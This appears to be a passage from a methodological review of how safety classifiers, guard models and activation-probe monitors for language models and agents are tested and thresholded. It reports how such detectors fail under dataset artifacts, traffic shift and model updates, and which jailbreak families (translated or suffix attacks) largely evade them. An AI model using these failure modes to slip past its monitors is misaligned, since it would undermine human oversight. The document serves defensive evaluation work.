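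The choice of unsafe items mattered just as much. In DonkeyRail's original test set, all 1,495 unsafe items contained one particular phrase and none of the 1,500 safe items did. On that set the AUROC was 0.998, and a threshold of 0.5 caught every unsafe item while flagging 29 safe ones. Xiao used a different definition, under which a reply was harmful if it made two later agents carry out the planted instruction, whatever its wording. Of Luna's 72 replies to planted instructions, 19 met this definition, and DonkeyRail missed eight of them. Across this round and an earlier one, the AUROC for harmful against harmless Luna replies was 0.53, barely better than guessing. (None of Sol's replies met the definition, so there is no detection rate for Sol.)

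Xiao also found that DonkeyRail's code estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of counting errors. For one of the simplest versions of the classifier, the published false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50.0%, but counting gives 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

### Blatant requests against bland ones

Many test sets pair openly harmful requests with everyday questions. Vocabulary alone can separate the two groups, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence that a gap would exist on harder test items.

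*SelfGrader* (2026) measured how often Llama Guard flagged harmless prompts from four public sets. It flagged none of the maths problems or programming tasks, 0.37% of the general instructions in AlpacaEval, and 5.40% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones. At those rates, a random sample of 20 prompts would produce no false positives 93% of the time if drawn from AlpacaEval, but only 33% of the time if drawn from OR-Bench. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), 11 of 805 AlpacaEval prompts and 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts were flagged, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

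Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on such pairings to tell harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was over 95% accurate on most of the same dataset combinations.

They then asked GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased. (The rephrased prompts might also have looked more like the safe training data in other ways, so phrasing may not be the whole explanation.)

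### Safe prompts that sound harmful

A contrast set makes the safe and unsafe prompts more alike. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, with 25 for each of ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, killing a Python process became killing a person.

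A classifier that relies on the word "kill" will give similar scores to a safe prompt and an unsafe prompt that both contain it. The highest safe score then rises towards the unsafe scores, or past them. Because the gap depends on that one score, a few safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones can close it, even in a test set of mostly bland prompts.

How far the score rises depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. A guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged only 12 of the 250. Even then, there would be a gap only if every unsafe prompt scored higher than those 12.

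*Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model). Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 113 prompts with one such word and four of the 113 prompts with three. Its average confidence on those four was 78%, so at least one safe prompt scored 0.78 or higher. Granite's false positives rose from two to 12 between the same groups. ShieldGemma had none in either group, which could mean that it can distinguish harmless prompts from unsafe ones or just that it flags very little. Testing only safe prompts can't determine which explanation is correct.

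Errors also tend to cluster in particular types of prompt. Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, which refuse or answer instead of giving a score. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those were among the 25 that asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without those 25 prompts, the full refusal rate would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%.

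By 2024, some newer models were answering nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to build a larger and harder set, *OR-Bench*. Mixtral wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that were meant to be safe but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. A subset of about 1,000, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains only prompts that at least three of the strongest models refused.

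A classifier's false-positive rate on a contrast set doesn't estimate its rate on ordinary traffic. If 1% of safe messages resembled XSTest and a classifier flagged 4.8% of those and 0.1% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 0.15%. Averaging scores across datasets can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, gives three datasets equal weight in its average, so XSTest's 450 handwritten prompts count as much as 5,083 prompts from real chatbot users.

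### When the source gives the label away

Developers often take safe items from one dataset and unsafe items from another. The datasets may differ in length, formatting and topic, and a classifier can use any of these differences to predict the label.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results, using probes trained on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so recognising any of these 11 was enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

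The usual way to test such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher mixes all the datasets, splits the items into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. Every test item then has close relatives in the training data. Fomin compared this with a leave-one-dataset-out design:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
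3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. For three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from combining the scores of many separately trained probes, whose scales can differ, but error rates within single datasets also rose. The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

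It's less clear that recognising the dataset caused the drop. Accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and removing the features that depended most on particular datasets made almost no difference. Fomin doesn't claim that those features were the cause.

The best threshold also depended on the dataset, ranging from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets left out of training. Two datasets had a best threshold of 0.01. One of them, BIPIA, is 95% malicious, so even flagging everything would give a high F1 score. The other, deepset, is only 37% malicious, and using 0.5 instead of 0.01 lowered F1 by 8 points. For jayavibhav, the dataset at 0.73, using 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point. The differences between thresholds therefore matter less in practice than the range suggests, but a developer who chose 0.5 from a gap in one dataset could still do badly on another.

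Wang and colleagues found larger failures with fewer data sources. They trained probes on one harmful dataset and one safe dataset, then tested them on the harmful requests in AdvBench. The probes missed between 57% and 99.6% of these requests. These figures were measured at one fixed threshold, so some probes may still have ranked harmful prompts above safe ones.

### Leaving out ambiguous items

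Researchers sometimes drop items that annotators disagree about. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the items whose scores would fall in or near the gap.

Suppose 10% of safe traffic is ambiguous, and a classifier flags 30% of that and none of the rest. Its false-positive rate on all safe traffic is 3%. A test with 1,000 unambiguous safe items would show no errors and give a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, a tenth of the actual rate. The bound is correct for unambiguous items but not for safe traffic as a whole.

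*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) split a test set for offensive language by how much annotators agreed, and found that a classifier did much worse on the disputed items, with a best F1 score of 0.574 on the most disputed group. According to the paper, a benchmark without disputed items can make a system look better than it is.

Some filters for labeller disagreement remove many more items than others. In *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled each item safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and the test set excludes only items that all three labelled differently. Requiring full agreement would remove far more. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two AI judges used a similar three-way scale to label 6,400 answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They gave opposite verdicts on 4% of the answers, and on another 21% only one judge chose the middle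 label. Keeping only the answers they agreed on would discard a quarter of the set, mostly from near the boundary. Some of those answers were unclear because a weak model had written them badly, but a classifier in use may also have to score badly written answers.

Ambiguity doesn't account for all unstable verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used a benchmark in which each item has one label under a strict policy and one under a lenient policy. They called an item ambiguous if the two labels differed. Some of the AI judges' verdicts flipped when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, and such flips on unambiguous items made up between 18% and 43% of all the flips they observed. Half of their sample was ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so the share on unambiguous items would probably be higher in the full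 benchmark.

A developer can keep the borderline items and report how much they affect the results. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) analyses its results three times, with borderline items excluded, counted as safe and counted as unsafe. If a gap appears in all three analyses, it doesn't depend on how the developer handled those items.

### Items written by the developer

A developer who writes test items while tuning a classifier tends to think of messages that the classifier already classifies correctly. If it gets one wrong, the developer may decide that the item was a poor example and reword it. After a few rounds of this, a gap between the safe and unsafe scores is almost inevitable.

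After collecting the data for the earlier round, Xiao deliberately fitted a simple rule to those items, checking replies for the specific output the planted instruction had asked for. The rule flagged 10 of the 13 harmful replies and none of the 192 harmless ones, whereas DonkeyRail had flagged seven harmful replies and 128 harmless ones at its default threshold. Xiao doesn't propose the rule as a defence, because it relies on knowing what the instruction asked for.

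Even a test set written by outsiders can lose its independence once developers act on its results. Röttger and colleagues reported in an early version of their paper that Meta's Llama 2 refused many safe prompts. Partly in response, Meta removed the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions it received before each conversation. Full refusals on XSTest's safe prompts then fell from 38% to 14%. The improvement may well be real, but new prompts would give a fairer measure of it.

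### Many items from one template

Xiao's 192 harmless test replies per model came from 24 request templates, each combined with eight different source emails. As with the templated prompts that Kaur describes, these replies aren't independent. With k items per template and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

equivalent number of independent items = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 192 items come in groups of eight, they are equivalent to 113 independent items when the correlation within a group is 0.1, 43 when it is 0.5, and 24 when it is 1. Adding more emails to the same templates hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of emails per template would be equivalent to no more than 48 independent items in total.

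The uncertainty in Xiao's results gives a rough idea of the real figure. DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's 192 replies, and if these were independent, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 30% to 43%. Xiao resampled whole templates instead and got an interval of 21.9% to 51.6%, which is 2.2 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 192 replies were worth about 40 independent ones. (The resampling also let the mix of the four kinds vary, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.)

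Xiao also set a stricter threshold for each model, using another 192 harmless replies from 24 other templates. The rule allowed up to three false alarms on these calibration replies, but none occurred. This is possible only if the four highest scores were tied. The threshold was therefore just above the highest safe score, much like one at the bottom edge of a gap. If the replies had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would have been 1.5%.

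On the new templates and email formats, this threshold flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). It caught only one of Luna's 19 harmful replies.

Counting the 24 templates instead of the 192 replies gives a bound of 11.7%. It holds however strongly replies from the same template are correlated, as long as the templates are drawn at random from the population. The bound covers Luna's result but not Sol's. If Sol's true rate had been 36%, the chance of seeing no alerts on 24 random templates would have been less than 1 in 40,000. The new items must therefore have differed systematically from the calibration items. Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so we can't tell which change mattered.

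In the earlier round, a threshold set in the same way produced no false alarms on 192 test replies, but these shared the same three templates as the calibration replies, so the test could hardly have revealed the problem. At a threshold of 0.5, all 64 replies of each kind had the same outcome, so the 192 replies provided little more information than three would have.

OR-Bench also has groups of related items, because its 80,000 prompts come from at most 20,000 original harmful prompts, each rewritten up to five times. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues varied the wording within each type and never tested the same double meaning twice, because similar test cases can make results unstable.

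### Wrong labels and extreme items

Item choice can also hide a gap, since mislabelled items can close one even if the classifier is perfect.

Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of OR-Bench's "safe" prompts are actually toxic. They assume that 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, and that 16% of the toxic rewrites and 96% of the safe ones passed it. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

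The hard subset could contain a higher share of toxic prompts. Models tend to refuse toxic prompts, so a subset chosen for refusals will tend to include more of them unless further checks remove them. At a rate of 1.8%, about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts would be toxic, which is more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset.

Extreme items can also close a gap when they are labelled correctly. If refusals matched a classifier's scores exactly, the hard subset would have the same highest score as all 80,000 prompts. If the scores followed a bell curve, that highest score would average about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the highest of 1,000 random prompts. If such a subset has no gap, we know that hard items exist but not how common they are.

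Developers of guard models often blame the labels for apparent errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its model's errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples of harmful answers that HarmBench's annotators missed and harmless answers that BeaverTails' annotators marked unsafe because the topic was sensitive. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the misses were harmless items mislabeled as unsafe, while only 3% of the false positives were mislabeled. If that is right, many of the lowest scores among items labeled unsafe in its benchmark belong to safe items.

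A blind review found fewer wrong labels than the review by HaloGuard's developers. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled all 84 answers on which an automated evaluator had disagreed with a human. They changed 18 labels, including 16 (22%) of the 74 apparent misses. The two reviews covered different data, so the difference doesn't prove that HaloGuard's developers were too generous to their own model.

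If reviewers check only the items where the classifier and the label disagree, the measured error rate can fall but never rise, even if they can't see the scores. Each label they change turns an apparent error into a correct answer, and any wrong labels that the classifier agrees with go unchecked. A developer who wants to correct the labels around a missing gap should therefore add a random sample of items where the classifier and the label agree, and have someone relabel both groups without seeing the scores.

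## Does a threshold keep its error rates when the traffic or the model changes?

A threshold's error rates often change when the traffic or the model changes. A threshold that flags 5% of safe messages from one source can flag 15% or 25% of those from another, and replacing the language model that a classifier depends on can have a similar effect. Collecting more messages from the original source doesn't fix either problem.

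### Sampling error and population shift

Suppose a developer uses calibration items to set a threshold t that should flag a target share of safe messages, such as 5%. The rate in use can miss the target for two reasons:

r_use(t) − target = [r_cal(t) − target] + [r_use(t) − r_cal(t)]

Here r_cal(t) is the true false-positive rate in the population the calibration items came from, and r_use(t) is the true rate in the traffic the classifier receives in use. The difference r_cal(t) − target is sampling error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. With a 5% target, it is typically about 1.6 percentage points for 200 safe items and 0.5 for 2,000. The difference r_use(t) − r_cal(t) comes from a shift in the population, and adding calibration items does not reduce it. The 95% bounds calculated earlier, such as 13.9% for 20 safe items, account only for sampling error.

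Sampling error alone can make a threshold unusable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read AI agents' activations. On a benchmark of web tasks, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent safe cases for setting a threshold. Even a threshold at the highest of 23 safe scores has up to an 8.9% chance (0.9^23) of an underlying false-positive rate above 10%. The paper therefore set no threshold, and it didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Six more safe cases would have been enough, since the chance falls below 5% with 29.

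In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured both kinds of error for seven models that judge images. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the roughly 4,800 safe training images in UnsafeBench. They then applied the same thresholds to new UnsafeBench images and to HoliSafe-Bench, a benchmark that pairs images with questions.

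Weng and colleagues calculated the scores in three ways. Averaged over the seven models, the false-positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on the new UnsafeBench images and 16.2% to 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench, depending on the method. With 4,800 safe images, sampling error in the threshold is about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the excess on HoliSafe-Bench came from the change of benchmark.

The rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With one of the three scores, the average over 15 wordings of the question put to the model, the rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 2.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Both models judged the same items, so a developer who knows only that the traffic will change can't predict whether the rate will rise or fall. One model, Llama 3.2, missed its 5% target even without a change of benchmark. It flagged 10.1% of the new safe UnsafeBench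 images, a difference too large to be sampling error.

Calibrating the scores didn't help either. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, about 30% of the items scoring 0.3 are unsafe. For the averaged score, the false-positive rates were 6.0% and 17.4% both before and after calibration. The rates couldn't change because the adjustment was an increasing curve for all seven models, and such a curve doesn't change the available operating points.

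### Curated prompts and real users

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published a similar test of jailbreak detectors. They used a linear probe and three other detectors that read a model's internal activity:

- MTK compares a prompt with known harmless and malicious prompts at successive layers of the model.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it were trained on the prompt.
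- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse.

They also included perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, as a simple baseline. They ran all five methods on four chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

The threshold for each combination was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts from real chatbot users, MTK flagged 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

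A threshold based on 200 prompts will rarely give an error rate of exactly 5%. But if ToxicChat prompts scored like Dolly prompts, the measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. It exceeded that level in 16 of the 20 combinations of method and model, and most of these results remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

To check whether a larger calibration set would have helped, Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold using ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly sample. The false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts caused the excess, not their number.

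Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low. This may be partly because MTK and the linear probe both use 300 other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Fomin's probe similarly flagged far fewer Enron emails after training on other Enron emails. But the use of similar examples can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity uses none and its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was still between 12.2% and 17.4%.

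HiddenDetect stayed closest to the 5% limit on false positives, with rates of 2.6% to 9.8% across the four models. But at those thresholds it caught only 13.1% of attacks on Llama-3 and 3.7% on Mistral, and a detector that flags so little can easily stay near the limit.

The results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations had false-alarm rates above 5%. Software labeled these prompts as harmless, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and WildChat thresholds likewise worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly thresholds did. In both cases, the false-alarm rate still changed somewhat on the new data.

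### The price of the correct rate

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought false-positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts back to around 5% but sharply reduced detection. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | False-positive rate, Dolly threshold | False-positive rate, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
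|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | about 5% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

MTK's false-positive rates fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate also dropped, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

Recalibration didn't make the detectors worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. The probe on Llama-2 could catch 95% of attacks only by flagging about a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. A developer who measured false alarms on Dolly prompts instead would have seen a rate of only about 5% at the same detection rate.

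Detectors miss more attacks when the target is stricter. With a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

The miss rate also depends on the traffic, because some attacks are much harder to detect than others. On Llama-2, the recalibrated MTK threshold caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu. MTK detected 11.2% of the 850 suffix attacks mentioned earlier, but 93.5% of the same requests with the suffixes removed. The miss rate can therefore rise several times over when attackers change methods, even if the false alarm rate stays on target.

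*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between attacks, using a classifier based on the meaning of the text. The default threshold of 0.25 caught every attack in two families, but a third family needed 0.03.

### Longer messages and longer tasks

Messages in deployment may be longer than those in the calibration set. If a probe scores every token and the classifier uses the highest score, a long harmless message is more likely to cross the threshold by chance. If the classifier averages the scores instead, a harmful sentence in a long document may barely change the average.

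*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats long inputs as a central problem. It introduces MultiMax, a way of combining token scores that generalised better to long inputs than averaging across tokens. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind now uses against cyber misuse.

For AI agents, the rate of false alarms per task also depends on the task's length. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that the false-positive rate per step is therefore not enough to determine the rate per task. If a monitor flags 1% of safe steps and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 9.6% of ten-step tasks and 39.5% of fifty-step tasks. In practice, errors within a task are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. A developer who needs to limit the false-alarm rate per task should calibrate the threshold on whole tasks of realistic length.

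### A threshold that nearly transferred

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its guard model decides an item only when its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the rest to a human or a stronger model. The researchers chose the threshold on development data so that the model would decide at least 80% of items. They then applied that threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, such as logs of AI agents' actions.

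One version of the model decided only 34% to 42% of the new items. A version whose training also penalised unjustified confidence decided 73% to 78%, and this training changed which items the model was confident about.

The reviewers' workload stayed nearly constant, but that doesn't mean the error rate did. On the items each version decided, the F1 score was 67% to 82% for the version with the extra training and 80% to 88% for the version without it. The version without it had an advantage because it decided mainly the easy items.

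### Why a new model can break an old threshold

A probe reads the activations of a particular language model. Replacing that model can change every score, even if the messages stay the same.

Suppose an update raises all scores by the same amount. Every unsafe item that scored above a given safe item still does, so the AUROC can't change. But the threshold stays where it was, so some safe items that were just below it are now above it.

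In the earlier example, where the bell curves have means of 0 and 5, a threshold of 2.5 flags 0.62% of safe items. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 6.7%, which raises false alarms from about 620 to 6,700 per 100,000 safe messages. The miss rate falls from 0.62% to 0.02%, and the AUROC stays at 0.9998. A developer who tested the updated model on 20 items per group would still find a gap 95% of the time, but it would typically run from 2.87 to 4.13, above the old threshold.

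An update can also stretch the scores. If safe scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ after the update, the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

If safe scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of safe items. If a model update raises the standard deviation to 1.3 with the same mean, the threshold flags 3.7%. If the update stretches unsafe scores in the same way, the order of the items doesn't change, so the AUROC again stays the same.

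### Eighteen tests of real updates

In another study from November 2026, Shire and Kim measured how much this matters for public language models. They trained a linear probe on each original model and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of safe calibration prompts. Then they replaced the model with an updated version and scored the same test prompts without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

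The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, with its chat version. In that case the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in the other 17. The table shows six of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
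|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a late training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 7B, chat | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

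(The ratios are averages over many random splits of the safe prompts, so the one for Mistral's base model is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

Detection rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled. The update from Mistral chat v0.1 to v0.2 instead halved detection. A drop in detection may be harder to notice in use than a rise in false alarms, because users complain about blocked messages but seldom report harmful ones that got through.

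Ten of the eighteen updates broke a threshold, but this doesn't establish a general rate, because eight of the ten came from a first group of nine cases that mostly compared a base model with its chat version. Shire and Kim chose those updates without a fixed rule and gave the chat models plain text instead of the proper chat format. They chose the other nine by a rule set in advance and mostly used the chat format. In that second group, the rate doubled or halved in three cases. The second group is probably the better guide because a company is more likely to replace one chat model with another, although nine cases are too few for a reliable rate.

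The threshold held well in the last stages of training for two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. Over four such steps, all small revisions of models that had already learned to chat, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of between 0.78 and 1.06. But the threshold doesn't hold after every small update. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral's base model for only 25 steps, the false-positive rate was off target by a typical factor of about 1.6 after training on general instructions and about 10 after training on safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful, but each result comes from a single training run.

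The error rate can also change for one kind of message while staying steady overall. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on the main test prompts rose by only 17%. But on XSTest's safe prompts, which share vocabulary with harmful ones, the probe produced 2.2 times as many false positives as before.

With a looser target of flagging 5% of safe prompts, the rate changed less in relative terms, but it still at least doubled in five of the 18 cases and again fell by more than half in one. For the Mistral base model, it rose about fivefold instead of seventeenfold, though the increase in percentage points was larger.

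Changes in the mean and spread of the safe scores explain most of these results. Shire and Kim examined seven layers for each of the nine updates in the second group, giving 63 cases. A calculation using only the change in the mean came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false-positive rate in 73% of cases. Adding the change in spread raised this to 90.5%. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so a developer can't use it to predict an update's effect before running the new model.

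### Resetting the threshold

A developer who has kept the safe calibration prompts can repair the false-positive rate without labelling anything new:

1. Run the stored prompts through the updated model.
2. Score them with the old probe.
3. Set a new threshold that flags the target share of them.

Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts in each of the nine cases in the first group. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. These are averages over many random splits, and a single reset is less exact. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, sampling error is typically about 0.3 percentage points, so one reset could easily give a true rate of 0.7% or 1.3%. (Other methods for choosing the threshold can limit the chance of exceeding the target.)

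Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral base model on the dataset with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the reset. Most of the apparent improvement came from flagging more content of every kind, safe and unsafe. For the other models, detection after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

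Developers also need to know when to reset the threshold, and AUROC is almost useless for this. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group. A check that looked for a large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, flagged only 1.9% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing how many stored safe prompts scored above the old threshold before and after the update flagged 93.6% of them, and raised no alarm for 88.6% of the combinations with smaller changes.

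Another possible repair is to convert the new model's activations back into the old model's format and keep the old threshold. With one conversion method, the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases, even though the AUROC did not fall much. A developer would therefore still have to measure the false-positive rate after converting.

Resetting a threshold works only for traffic similar to the stored prompts. If Tehabsim and colleagues had updated one of their models and reset its threshold on the same Dolly prompts, the detector would again have flagged about 5% of Dolly prompts, but it could still have flagged real users' prompts at several times that rate. A developer should therefore replace old calibration prompts as the traffic changes and have people label the new ones. A reset on unlabelled traffic would count any unsafe messages as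 safe and set the threshold too high.

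## How can a threshold be estimated so that it holds on new items?

A developer can set a threshold that very probably keeps one error rate below a chosen limit, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. This requires enough labelled items, drawn at random from the traffic the classifier will be used on. A 5% limit on false positives requires at least 59 safe items.

### A procedure in four steps

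1. Choose the error to cap, its limit α and the tolerated risk of failure δ. For example, the classifier should flag at most 5% of safe messages, with at most a 5% chance that the true rate is higher.
2. Divide the labelled items into training, calibration and test sets, keeping related items together.
3. Freeze the classifier, score the safe calibration items and set the threshold with the order-statistic rule explained below.
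4. Score the test items once and report both error rates with exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals.

In the first step, the limit α is a percentage of messages, while δ is the percent chance of drawing a calibration set so unusual that the threshold exceeds that limit.

The calibration items must be new to the classifier because training tends to push the scores of safe and unsafe training items apart. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order-statistic rule fails if the developer has already used all the safe items for training. A developer who changes the threshold after seeing the test results has used the test items for calibration, and needs to test the new threshold on new items.

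The image-recognition study *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) separated its data into five sets, with 45,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing the best version of the classifier, 2,000 for building confidence scores, 1,000 for calibration and 10,000 for the final test.

Most of the examples below cap false positives, because safe items are easier to collect. A developer who worries more about misses can apply the same rule to the unsafe items, starting from the other end of the scale.

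### The order-statistic rule

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) proposes sorting the n safe calibration scores and using the k-th smallest as the threshold, which leaves n − k safe calibration items above it. k must be large enough for the threshold to hold on new items.

Let t* be the lowest threshold with a true false-positive rate of α or less. The k-th smallest safe score breaks the limit only if it is below t*, which means that at least k of the n safe items scored below t*. Each safe item does so with probability at most 1 − α. The number that do is therefore no more likely to reach k than the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α:

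P(false-positive rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If ties are impossible, the two sides are equal. The developer uses the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ, because a lower threshold misses fewer unsafe items. The earlier bound for a sample with no errors is the case k = n.

Tong and colleagues compared the order-statistic rule with the usual method, which takes the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the safe items in the sample. They used 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 items split about evenly between the two classes. Scores in the two classes followed normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about half of the thresholds chosen by the usual method had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.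 The order-statistic rule kept the rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

The usual method fails so often because it sets the threshold to reach the limit exactly, which leaves no margin for sampling error. With 500 safe items, it allows 25 above the threshold, and the formula gives a 55% chance of exceeding the limit. Cross-validation estimates the same rate differently but also adds no margin.

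The rule assumes that the safe items are independent draws from one population, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. The rule also doesn't limit the miss rate. For developers with no particular limit α in mind, Tong and colleagues plot the range of detection rates that each possible α would allow.

### The minimum number of items

The highest safe score is the strictest threshold the rule can choose. Its chance of breaking the limit is at most (1 − α)^n, so the rule works only if

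n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit α | Risk of failure δ | Minimum number of safe items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

(The preprint by Tong and colleagues swaps the first two numbers, 29 and 45.) A limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many items. Reducing the risk of failure, δ, requires a smaller increase. For a 5% limit, cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum only from 59 items to 90.

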